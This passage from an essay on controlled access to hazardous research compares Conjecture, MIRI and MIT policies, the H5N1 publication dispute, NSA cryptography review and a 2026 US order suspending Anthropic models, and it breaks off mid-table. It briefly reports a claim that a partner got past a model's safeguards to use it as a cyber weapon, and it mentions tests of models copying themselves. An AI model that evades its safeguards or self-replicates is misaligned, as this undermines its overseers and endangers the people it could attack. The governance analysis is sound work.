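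But an imperfect defence can still be worth having. Alexanian argued in the Microsoft Research podcast that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody produces it, so a check at the point of production can stop many designs that nobody could prevent an AI tool from writing. Horvitz also says the arrangement doesn't rely on secrecy, because qualified scientists can get the material. Their access answers the complaint that nobody can improve the defences, but not Valencia's worry about what a determined attacker with similar tools could rebuild.

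How much the restriction achieves also depends on how many such attackers there are. Diggans told reporters that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and WBHM quotes him as saying that the number of people really trying to misuse the technology "may be very close to zero". If he is right, the restriction is less necessary, though it is also less of a burden than it would be in a field where thousands of people needed the data. The figure needs some caution, because his company sells DNA and a count of suspicious orders leaves out any that the software missed, which are the orders the study was about.

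Microsoft says that the arrangement allows other scientists to repeat and extend the work, and this may be true for approved readers. But an approved reader who finds an error may be unable to publish the sequences that prove it, because they have promised confidentiality. Other scientists would then have to decide whether to believe the authors or the critic without seeing the sequences. Microsoft does not explain what approved readers may publish. An agreement could let them report any result that doesn't reveal a sequence, and let the committee confirm disputed details to a journal's referees.

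Asking for an affiliation creates another difficulty, because an independent researcher or the small company in Nairobi may have nobody to vouch for them, while a professor at a well-known university can quickly prove that she is a real scientist. Their use for the data might be just as good as hers, and the company's is arguably better, because its customers are exposed until it fixes its software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* treats equitable access as a principle to balance against security. That framework covers AI tools, not research data, but the same problem arises with both. Microsoft describes no appeal for a refused applicant and no other way for someone without an institution to establish trust. A committee could accept references from known scientists, or let an applicant send in a program for IBBIS to run on the sequences, so that the applicant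 learned the program's score without holding the files.

Finally, the arrangement depends on one organisation, IBBIS. Microsoft says that stewardship will pass to other trusted organisations if IBBIS cannot continue, which is more than most proposals for tiered access offer. But it doesn't say who would choose the successor, or whether the remaining endowment would go with the files. A new custodian would also need the signed agreements and a list of who holds copies, since it could not enforce promises it didn't know about. It would also need to know whether it had the power to release the material or only the duty to guard it. If that power belonged to IBBIS and nobody passed it on, the successor might keep the files safe for decades with no authority to release them.

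## What authors and their employers may change

A study's authors and their employer have usually decided how much of it to release before a custodian or journal sees it. They can also change that decision more easily than outsiders can, because they hold the files. Organisations divide this power differently. At Conjecture and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two small AI safety groups, staff could easily restrict research but needed an explicit decision to release it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead made its researchers ask permission to restrict their work.

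### Conjecture's rule of unanimity

The company Conjecture feared that its own safety research might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could have this effect, such as a faster way to train a model or the news that Conjecture is interested in one. The policy doesn't cover information that would merely embarrass the company.

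Each project's access level is secret, private or public. Secret projects are open only to people on a written list, private projects to a loosely defined group such as the staff of two organisations, and public projects to everyone. An "infohazard coordinator" sees every project and sets its initial level with the project's leader. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, who ran the company.

| Change | Who must agree |
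|---|---|
| Start a project as secret | Anyone may ask, and the coordinator must justify a refusal |
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every project member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader, once somebody has made the case |

Conjecture was still recruiting the trusted outsiders when it published these rules. It was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

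The company justified its caution by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will. A similar calculation shows how hard it can be to release harmless work. If each of a harmless project's ten members independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to publish it, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Real colleagues can win over a doubter, so the true figure would probably be higher, but one nervous person could still keep the work from the public.

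Conjecture restricted whole projects because staff can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred, and it accepted that this would hide some harmless material. Members of a secret project could agree in writing to share certain details with a wider group. The company reviewed the policy every quarter, when project leaders could check that the lists of readers were up to date. Nobody had to ask at these reviews whether a project still needed to be secret, so a restriction lasted until someone proposed ending it.

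Leahy could not open a project alone, but he could keep people out. If a team unanimously wanted to admit a new reader to a secret, he could veto the decision, though he was supposed to do so only if he knew something the team didn't. He also judged whether a leak was deliberate, and the penalty for a deliberate leak was dismissal. (Another executive would judge Leahy himself.)

According to Wikipedia, Connor Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. The policy names three people, in order, to succeed him as coordinator, but it is unclear whether Conjecture still used the policy when he left.

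Conjecture doesn't say whether ordinary members who leave a project still count when "all members" must agree to a release. If they do, a former employee who never answers email could keep a project closed for good, but if they don't, a company could get a release approved by moving the only objector to another team.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI, a nonprofit, worked mainly on alignment theory. In November 2018 its executive director announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Most AI researchers at the time posted their papers online as soon as they had written them. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called the policy the "most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to fears about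 AI.

Soares thought that nobody could predict where a theoretical insight would lead, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for an answer, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it. If MIRI's theory of alignment turned out to be like interval arithmetic, the institute should spread it as widely as possible. If it was more like probability theory, publishing it might help people build the systems that MIRI feared. It could take years to find out which it was.

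He also wanted the researchers to feel free to explore ideas. Some of them, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, because they expected to have to publish whatever they found. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. The only evidence is their own impressions, but if they were right, a review just before publication comes too late to give this benefit, because researchers need to know from the start that they may keep the result to themselves.

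Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get criticism from other scientists and persuade donors that its work deserved money. He expected MIRI to face most of these difficulties in full.

The policy was less strict in practice. Evan Hubinger explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that when he joined from an internship at OpenAI, he and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. A commenter on his post thought that people on a project should be able to publish without any bureaucracy if they all considered the work obviously fit to publish, but worried that people whose careers depend on publishing would reach that conclusion too easily.

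Two years after Soares's announcement, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Other scientists could have helped answer that question, but they hadn't seen the work.

The failure exposes a weakness in the release rule, which requires somebody to expect a specific safety benefit. A dead end rarely seems to offer one, although knowing about it might save another team a year. Writing up failed work is also tedious. Notes on a failed project can therefore stay closed long after people have stopped thinking they are dangerous, because nobody has a reason to release them.

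By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had turned mainly to informing policymakers and the public, though it still supported some alignment research. It also still had difficulty with donors. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of what the institute had produced and what it had cost, adding that dangerous projects could at least be described in outline. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that people overestimate how much the institute had withheld out of fear of speeding up AI. He said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He described the closed-by-default stance as one MIRI had adopted years ago, and it is not clear whether the institute ever formally ended it.

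### MIT's permission to restrict

Universities have different reasons to worry about secrecy, because they teach students and have to resist pressure from sponsors. After the attacks of September 2001, pressure grew in the United States to treat research results as sensitive, and MIT asked a committee of professors to review its rules. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) explained that any campus project requiring restrictions on publication or access already needed prior approval from the Provost, the university's chief academic officer. MIT had granted no such approvals since 1975.

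The committee recommended keeping things that way, with no classified research on campus and no student thesis that depended on classified material. It also advised MIT to keep refusing sponsors who asked to check results for "sensitive" information before publication, because the word had no consistent definition and a sponsor could use it to object to almost anything.

Chan and colleagues had a legal reason as well. Most fundamental research is exempt from the American rules that require a licence to share certain technical information with foreigners, but a project loses the exemption if the university agrees to restrict its results. Accepting a sponsor's restriction could therefore make the project subject to the licence rules too.

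MIT ran a separate site, Lincoln Laboratory, where professors could do classified research. The committee would also let the government use specialised campus facilities for secret work in an emergency, with the Provost's permission and a fixed end date.

MIT also had some experience of ending secrecy. During the Second World War it housed the Radiation Laboratory, where nearly 4,000 people developed radar in secret. At the end of the war the staff wrote up what they had learnt in 28 volumes, which physicists and engineers used as textbooks for a generation. Part of the contrast with MIRI's abandoned project is that the radar work succeeded, but the radar researchers also had a planned and staffed effort to write up their findings.

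The rule does much more to stop sponsors from restricting research than to stop researchers from withholding their own, because the committee did not examine how individual professors choose to communicate their findings. Suppose that the hospital team from the earlier example worked at MIT. If a sponsor insisted that the team withhold its program for writing fraudulent emails, the team would have to ask the Provost. If the team never posted the program, probably nobody would ask why.

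### Why authors and employers may choose badly

Academic authors usually gain more from openness, because promotion committees give little credit for controlled access and running it costs money. The academic who wrote *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* sits on such committees and recalls that it took years to get them to value even open-source software alongside papers.

But authors can also gain from restriction. A result that is too dangerous to share sounds important, and Zachary Lipton suspected OpenAI of roughly this motive when it withheld GPT-2. Secrets also give people status among their colleagues. Conjecture seems to have anticipated this, since it told staff that knowing a secret was no sign of rank and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. Withholding data also makes an author's mistakes harder to find.

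Employers also have a commercial motive to restrict access, because information that is dangerous to spread is often also profitable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies might protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It notes that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Theft could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build, and some of these techniques might also make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

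A company may have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the same technique. If an engineer finds a way to train a model at half the cost, her employer will want to keep it from competitors, and can also truthfully say that a reckless competitor might use it to build something dangerous. The employer may sincerely hold both reasons, but an outsider can't tell whether it would have withheld the technique if secrecy had cost it money.

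Conjecture tried to prevent this confusion by limiting its policy to hazards and excluding reputation. The rule is sensible, but the policy's examples of hazards were mostly ways to train models faster, which any AI company would want to keep secret anyway. Nobody outside a secret project could check that its members had applied the rule honestly.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave it to companies to decide which techniques deserve protection. Their scheme has five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable adversary. These levels describe how hard something is to steal and are separate from access levels, which describe who may see it. The first two security levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal labelling of data and a programme for detecting disloyal staff. The top two may involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits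 on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

The measures are so intrusive because people can remember a technique and take that knowledge elsewhere. The experts consulted considered human sources a highly feasible route for every kind of adversary, and employees can accidentally reveal a technique in a conversation or a conference talk. An employer that seriously wants to restrict a technique must therefore restrict its researchers as well as their papers. This also limits what an employer can achieve by raising a paper's access level late, since it can restrict access to the code but can't erase what people remember from reading it.

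Commercial caution can also lead companies to withhold findings that would make AI safer. The forum post *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes a hypothetical employee of a large technology company whose team has found something useful for alignment. The employee asks around for a while but gives up, because the company won't pursue a finding that doesn't make its products more capable and won't publish one that outsiders might use to guess what products are coming.

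The post's author proposed a shared private archive, where researchers from any organisation could deposit such work for a few approved readers. About a dozen people in the field thought the idea might be useful, but none was keen to run it. The author also came to expect that employees of large organisations would deposit nothing they wouldn't have published openly. IBBIS, the nonprofit that holds the restricted protein-design data, had an endowment to pay for vetting readers, but the archive had no such money. Even with it, the company in the story would still have had to agree.

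### What the largest laboratories let outsiders check

Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks. The resulting reports contain research, though they are not quite research papers, and each company decides how much of that research the public can see.

Vishwarupe and colleagues found that practice varies. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to giving outside reviewers a private version, which is a form of tiered access. OpenAI describes the severe risks it tracks and names outside evaluators, including government institutes in the United States and Britain.

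Even so, outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. Anthropic released an unusually large amount of material about its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and government and academic groups evaluated the model independently. But important sections of the risk report were redacted, and many of the tests relied on the company's internal methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they thought it was the most cooperative case of disclosure.

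The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored AI developers on what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, and six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about their models. Some of what these companies withhold may be hazardous, but it is hard to believe that all of it is. A company can most easily show that a particular redaction is about safety by being open about everything else, which it can't do if it publishes almost nothing about the model.

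### Should authors be able to raise a level but not lower it?

One way to handle these incentives is to let any author restrict an artefact further at any time, but let only someone who isn't an author open it up. This rule is attractive because a hasty release is permanent. A doctoral student in the hospital team couldn't post the fraud program the night before a job interview, but if she became worried about a program that was already online, she could take it down without waiting for a committee.

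The rule would work badly if an author had something to hide. Suppose the hospital team's course didn't really halve the number of clicks. Fewer people saw the test emails in the second round of the experiment because the hospital's own filter blocked many of them. Another researcher suspects this and asks for the dataset. The lead author raises its access level so that nobody outside the team can see it, and explains that it contains personal details about hospital staff. This is true, and it was the original reason for controlling access. Meanwhile the article still says that the course works, and hospitals keep buying the course.

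The one-way rule even gives her an excuse. When the other researcher complains, she can say she would love to share the data but no longer has the power to.

Outside checks are rare, so authors may not need to hide much. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about testing models for dangerous behaviour, two about understanding models' inner workings and one about robustness. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0 to 27.8%.

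Navaie's conclusion that verification cannot be common in the field may well be right, but the evidence for it is thin. Navaie coded all the papers alone, and the interval accounts only for the small sample, not for coding errors or the possibility that the ten papers are unusual. The measure also misses replications done after a paper appears, because it depends on what each paper cites. Navaie calls the pilot indicative and is preparing a larger study of at least 30 papers, each read by two people. If that study also found no cases in 30 papers, the interval's upper limit would fall to about 11%.

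Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations in some depth. Authors seem much more willing to admit weaknesses than to have someone else look for them, though perhaps nobody offers to look.

### Making the claim shrink with the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that most of machine learning requires more evidence for more important claims, but they find the reverse for claims that a powerful model is safe. In May 2026, they proposed a three-tier system to the NeurIPS conference in which the conclusions authors may draw depend on what they let others check. Authors could still restrict whatever they like, but they wouldn't benefit from doing so.

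| Tier | What the authors must show | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything needed to repeat the test, to everyone | Any ordinary conclusion |
| Controlled | The evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary with reasons for the redactions to everyone | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Claim-restricted | The claim, and the reasons why not even a panel can check it | Background only |

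Authors would list every safety claim in the paper and choose a tier for each. Ordinary reviewers would then check that the tier fits the claim. An author who put "this model is below the danger threshold" in the last tier would have to narrow the claim to what readers can accept without seeing the evidence. If the paper's main finding depended on such a claim, the conference should not accept the paper as empirical work on the safety of frontier models.

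This would change what the hospital study's author stands to gain. The proposal covers claims about highly capable general-purpose models, so her paper would probably fall outside it, but the same principle applies. She could still withhold the dataset from the public. If she let a confidential panel examine it, the panel might notice the blocked emails. If she refused the panel too, she could mention that her team had seen fewer clicks, but she could no longer tell hospitals that the course works. Nobody would have to accuse her of hiding something or prove it, which would be difficult.

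An honest author who tests whether a model can help design a weapon may have excellent evidence and good reasons to show it to no one. The proposal would still reduce her claim as much as the dishonest author's. This seems unfair to her but reasonable for the reader, who cannot tell the two authors apart.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also anticipate some of the ways authors might try to avoid the rules altogether. The rules would still cover a paper about a smaller model if the paper reported any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyber-attacks or copying itself. This applies whatever the test found, so an author could not avoid the rules by playing down an alarming result.

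The proposal is less effective against an employer with a trade secret. A company that withholds a cheaper training method makes no safety claim that it could lose, though it would still benefit if people believed it withheld the method for the public good. The proposal also assumes that authors want their paper in NeurIPS. A university researcher who needs the publication would probably accept a weaker claim, but a company can immediately publish the stronger version on its own website.

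The same principle could repair the one-way rule for papers that do go to a conference, if it also applied after publication. An author who raised an artefact's access level would have to say so on the article, and any conclusion that depended on the artefact would carry a warning until a reader outside her team had checked it. The frightened student could still take down her program within the hour without casting doubt on the article's main result, which doesn't rest on the program. The lead author who locked away the dataset would immediately put her main result in doubt. She could remove the warning by letting an independent reader check the result against the data, even if the rule prevented her from opening the data to everyone.

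## What journals, advisory boards and governments may change

Journals, advisory boards and governments rarely hold a paper's files, so their power over its access level depends on how they can influence the people who hold them. An advisory board can only make recommendations, a journal can refuse to publish, and a government can sometimes threaten prison. These powers are hard to separate in practice, because people listen more carefully to advice from an agency that could also give orders.

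### How an advisory board reversed itself on bird flu

In August 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1, a bird flu virus, to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. The World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases since 2003, but more than half of those patients had died. The virus hardly ever spread between people, but each team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

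The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both studies, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

The board had no power to enforce this. It also recognised that some people, such as scientists who track the virus in poultry, needed the missing details to know which mutations to look for. The government said it would work on a way to get the details to them. In effect, the board wanted an open article and controlled access to the methods and mutations.

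Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on a written plan for giving the omitted material to responsible scientists who asked for it. No such plan existed. It would have had to specify who kept the files, whether a laboratory in a country with many H5N1 cases could have them, and what would happen to a reader who passed them on. American law made these decisions harder, because export controls may apply to a paper that is no longer openly published.

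At a WHO meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, 22 experts and officials concluded that nobody could set up a system for restricted sharing quickly, and that publishing both papers in full after a delay would do more for public health than publishing parts of them immediately.

The authors then revised their manuscripts, mostly to add explanation. Fouchier's new version made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions.

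The board explained that it no longer thought the details would immediately help anyone misuse the research. It had also heard more about how knowing the mutations could help countries watch for a pandemic, and it worried that withholding them would damage the international cooperation on which flu surveillance depends. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, later complained to the NIH that the agenda had favoured publication.

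The government accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, six months after the board asked for redactions.

The board had learnt more about how dangerous the viruses were before it reversed its advice, so the reversal doesn't prove that it was wrong the first time. It had asked for controlled access in December, but by March the only practical choices were to publish everything or to withhold the details from everyone. Some members might still have preferred controlled access if a custodian like IBBIS had existed. The restriction also started late, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave any advice.

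### From threats to voluntary review in cryptography

In the late 1970s, American cryptographers had a similar dispute with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The agency had a near monopoly on cryptography until academics began to publish strong encryption methods. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published many of their papers. He warned that publishing this work or presenting it at international meetings might break weapons export rules, which also covered codes. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the NSA denied having asked him to.

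Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, had planned for two of his students to present papers at a conference that October. After taking legal advice, he gave their talks himself, with the students beside him, because a long court case could have ruined their careers before they began.

In April 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. He could have gone to prison for discussing the device. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

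The threats also had a legal weakness. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the arms rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography would violate the constitutional protection of speech.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In a speech in January 1979 he argued that some published work could harm national security, and he asked for a discussion with academics. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought together a Public Cryptography Study Group, and in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system of review before publication. Its main terms were these:

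- The NSA would tell researchers what kinds of paper it wanted to see, and authors could send them in before publication.
- The NSA would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- If the author disagreed, a committee of five would give an opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names suggested by the Council.
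- Neither the author nor the journal had to follow the NSA's suggestions or the committee's opinion.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought restraint would hold back useful research and that the NSA had not shown it was necessary.

Authors sent papers to the NSA, and by most accounts it asked for changes to only a few of them. The NSA may have used its influence sparingly, or researchers with the most sensitive papers may never have sent them.

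The system worked best when both sides wanted to stay on good terms. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox employee and one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. Xerox agreed, but John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet. After that, neither Xerox nor the NSA could control access to the paper.

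The NSA's one advantage over the flu board was that it knew which codes other countries used and which ones it could break, so it could see dangers that an author could not. But it could not explain those dangers without giving away secrets, so an author often had to decide whether to trust it. A company that asks a university team not to publish an attack on its AI model may put the team in the same position, because the company's evidence that the attack is dangerous may be confidential.

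### What a journal can refuse

A journal can decline a paper. In 2003 the editors of leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, agreed in a joint statement that a paper should be changed or rejected if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. Under a similar rule in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the publisher Springer declines a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit. It may take expert advice or send the manuscript to a separate review of only that risk. Springer may also correct, retract or remove a published article, so a journal can raise a paper's access level after publication, but only for its own copy.

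Journals can also refuse to restrict access to a paper. In 2005 the US health department asked *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a paper by two Stanford researchers, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu, on how a terrorist could poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin and how to prevent such an attack. The journal delayed the paper, met officials to hear their case, and then published it in full.

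A journal's power to refuse a paper is weaker in AI than it was in biology in 2011. Fouchier and Kawaoka needed a journal to reach most of their readers because biologists rarely posted papers online before review. AI researchers routinely do, so thousands of people may have read a dangerous paper before an editor first sees it.

The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on AI alignment, requires authors to post their paper under their own names on a standard public server before they submit it. The only exceptions are for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept. The journal began by inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

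The Alignment Journal does not appear to have a policy on hazardous papers. In its first announcement, it promised "an ethics review for demonstrable, immediate harms", but didn't say who would carry out the review or what they could do. It also warned against being too confident that anyone can judge a paper's long-term effects on the world. In April 2026 it listed the policies it had yet to settle, which included appeals and conflicts of interest but not hazardous papers.

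An ethics review would probably catch a paper that named the hospital's employees who were easiest to deceive. It is less clear that a review would catch a theoretical insight like those MIRI withheld, because any harm would be delayed and hard to demonstrate.

Even if the editors found a hazard, rejecting the paper would not restrict access to it, because the paper would stay wherever it was already available. The journal also plans to publicly announce papers that pass the editors' first screening so that researchers can volunteer to review them, which could draw attention to a danger the editors had missed.

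The journal has more influence when it pushes for openness. It values a result less if other researchers can't reproduce it or build on it, and it strongly encourages authors to share data and code. Each accepted paper will carry a "reviewer abstract", a short guide by a reviewer that should say whether the authors have withheld anything others need to repeat the work. An author with a good reason to withhold her code would still have a harder time getting published. The editors could ask her to lower the code's access level and reject the paper if she refused.

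The gap is less serious than it might seem because the journal mainly wants theory. It expects to reject most papers that only report tests of what a model can do or new ways to attack one. Those papers are more likely to contain material that somebody could misuse immediately, and their authors will mostly submit them to conferences.

### What the US government may restrict in research it pays for

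In 1985, President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) limited the US government's control over research it funds, which includes much of the research done at American universities. The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial development and other work normally kept private. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government has to classify it. Otherwise, the government may restrict how researchers do or report the work only where a statute provides for this.

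An agency is supposed to decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards the money, and to check its grants periodically afterwards.

The directive leaves the government without a middle level. Suppose that a federal agency had paid for the hospital study, and an official thought that only builders of email filters should see the fraud program. The agency could ask the team to restrict it, and the team could agree. But the agency couldn't order this for unclassified fundamental research merely by calling the program "sensitive". (It could put a right of approval over publications into the contract from the start. The work might then no longer count as fundamental research, which is one reason why MIT refuses such terms.)

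This protects researchers from vague secrecy, but it also gives a seriously worried official a reason to classify more than necessary. Classification would keep the program from the people who build the filters as well.

NSDD-189 appears to still be in force in 2026. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed it in November 2001, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2010. Because it is a presidential directive, a president could withdraw it without asking Congress. Its exception for statutes is also wide, since it covers export controls.

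Biology has the most detailed rules for research that is sensitive but not classified. On 29 March 2012, the government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. Agencies had to look for such research among the projects they funded and agree on ways to reduce the risk. If that wasn't enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the research in line with NSDD-189, or stop funding it.

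The third option doesn't change any paper's access level, but it is the strongest in practice because a researcher who loses her grant may never get the result that somebody would have wanted to restrict.

Another policy in 2014 made universities responsible for reviewing their own projects, and in May 2024 the White House science office replaced the earlier rules with a single policy that covered more pathogens. The lead researcher would first assess whether the policy covered her project. A committee at her university would check her assessment, and the funding agency would have to approve a risk management plan, which could cover how she communicated the results. Experiments likely to make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic would also need a review at government department level. The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

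On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Until then, agencies were to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. Anyone who broke the rules could lose federal funding for life-science research for up to five years. In July the NIH suspended dozens of studies. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy, and universities kept using the 2024 one.

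A researcher who started a project in those months could therefore follow the written rules and still not know whether the government would let her finish it. Bloomfield and colleagues, who proposed the Biosecurity Data Levels, wanted an independent board with guaranteed deadlines partly because of this kind of uncertainty.

None of these biology rules would cover most of the AI research that worries people. They apply to pathogens and toxins, and they work mainly through federal grants, while the largest AI companies pay for their own research. To restrict that research, the government would need a new law, an agreement with the company doing it, or an existing power that it could interpret broadly enough to apply.

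### What happened when a government gave an order

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used such a power against Anthropic. The case concerned access to models, not research papers, but it shows how fast an outsider with legal authority can raise an access level, and that the same outsider can lower it again.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

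The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and could use the model as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow trick that revealed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

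On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100 of them. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. The models had been offline for 18 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

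The Commerce Department alone made both decisions. It had imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence and doesn't require public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the responsible bureau, told Congress that the letter hadn't gone through a review by other departments and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore impose the restriction quickly and remove it without anyone else's consent.

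The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who types a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code, and that the department's past rules suggest this isn't an export. The essay also mentions an exception for software already widely available, which reflects the constitutional protection of free access to information.

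Publication gives a paper similar protection, so a team that restricts access to its work may make it easier for a government to restrict it further. A fraud program on a public website would be hard to bring under export controls. If the team instead gave the program to five vetted companies, it could not claim that the program was public, and the government might be able to forbid the team from sharing it with a foreign company. Fouchier faced a similar problem in 2012, when the Dutch government insisted that he needed an export licence to send his unpublished manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April.

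After a government has issued one order, a request may be enough to get further restrictions. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, didn't object to the extra testing, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. The cryptographers of 1981 had also agreed to a voluntary system after a few years of threats, so it is unclear how freely they agreed.

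### Reports that two governments would have to approve

AI 2040 is a scenario with policy proposals. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Its proposals differ in how much research the public could see.

Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a guarded area with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would report on what happened there, such as what the newest systems could do. Both sides, which from the context means the two governments, would have to approve the form of each report before it left the area, and parts of it could be blacked out.

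Either government could therefore block the release of a passage. If an auditor found that an American company had trained a political bias into its model, the Chinese government might want to publish the finding, and the American government could stop it. Requiring both governments' approval also makes it more likely that passages are withheld when they should be released, as does any rule that gives several parties a veto. The proposal doesn't describe anyone who could settle a disagreement.

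The scenario's writers prefer "total research transparency", under which almost all algorithms, code and experiments would be open to everyone, while model weights and some data would stay private. They think that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret AI projects, and that outside experts would catch mistakes that a small group of auditors would miss. They also admit that transparency would have drawbacks, such as that a company might avoid research that could make it look bad if it could not keep the results private.

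Secrecy would also achieve less than it seems to. The writers guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, and about 47% under filtered transparency, because researchers would still go home and remember what they had seen. The figure would fall to about 14% only if researchers could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. The writers call these estimates very rough and say they are not security experts. If the estimates are roughly right, filtering would protect only about 30% of the progress that would leak under total transparency, even if two governments argued over every line of a report.

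### Who can appeal

Outsiders can make mistakes when they restrict research or allow its release. The people in these cases had very different ways of contesting a decision.

| Decision | Who could contest a restriction | Who could contest a release |
|---|---|---|
| The flu board's advice, 2011–12 | The authors and journals, who could revise the papers or ignore the advice | Nobody had a formal appeal, though the government didn't have to accept the advice |
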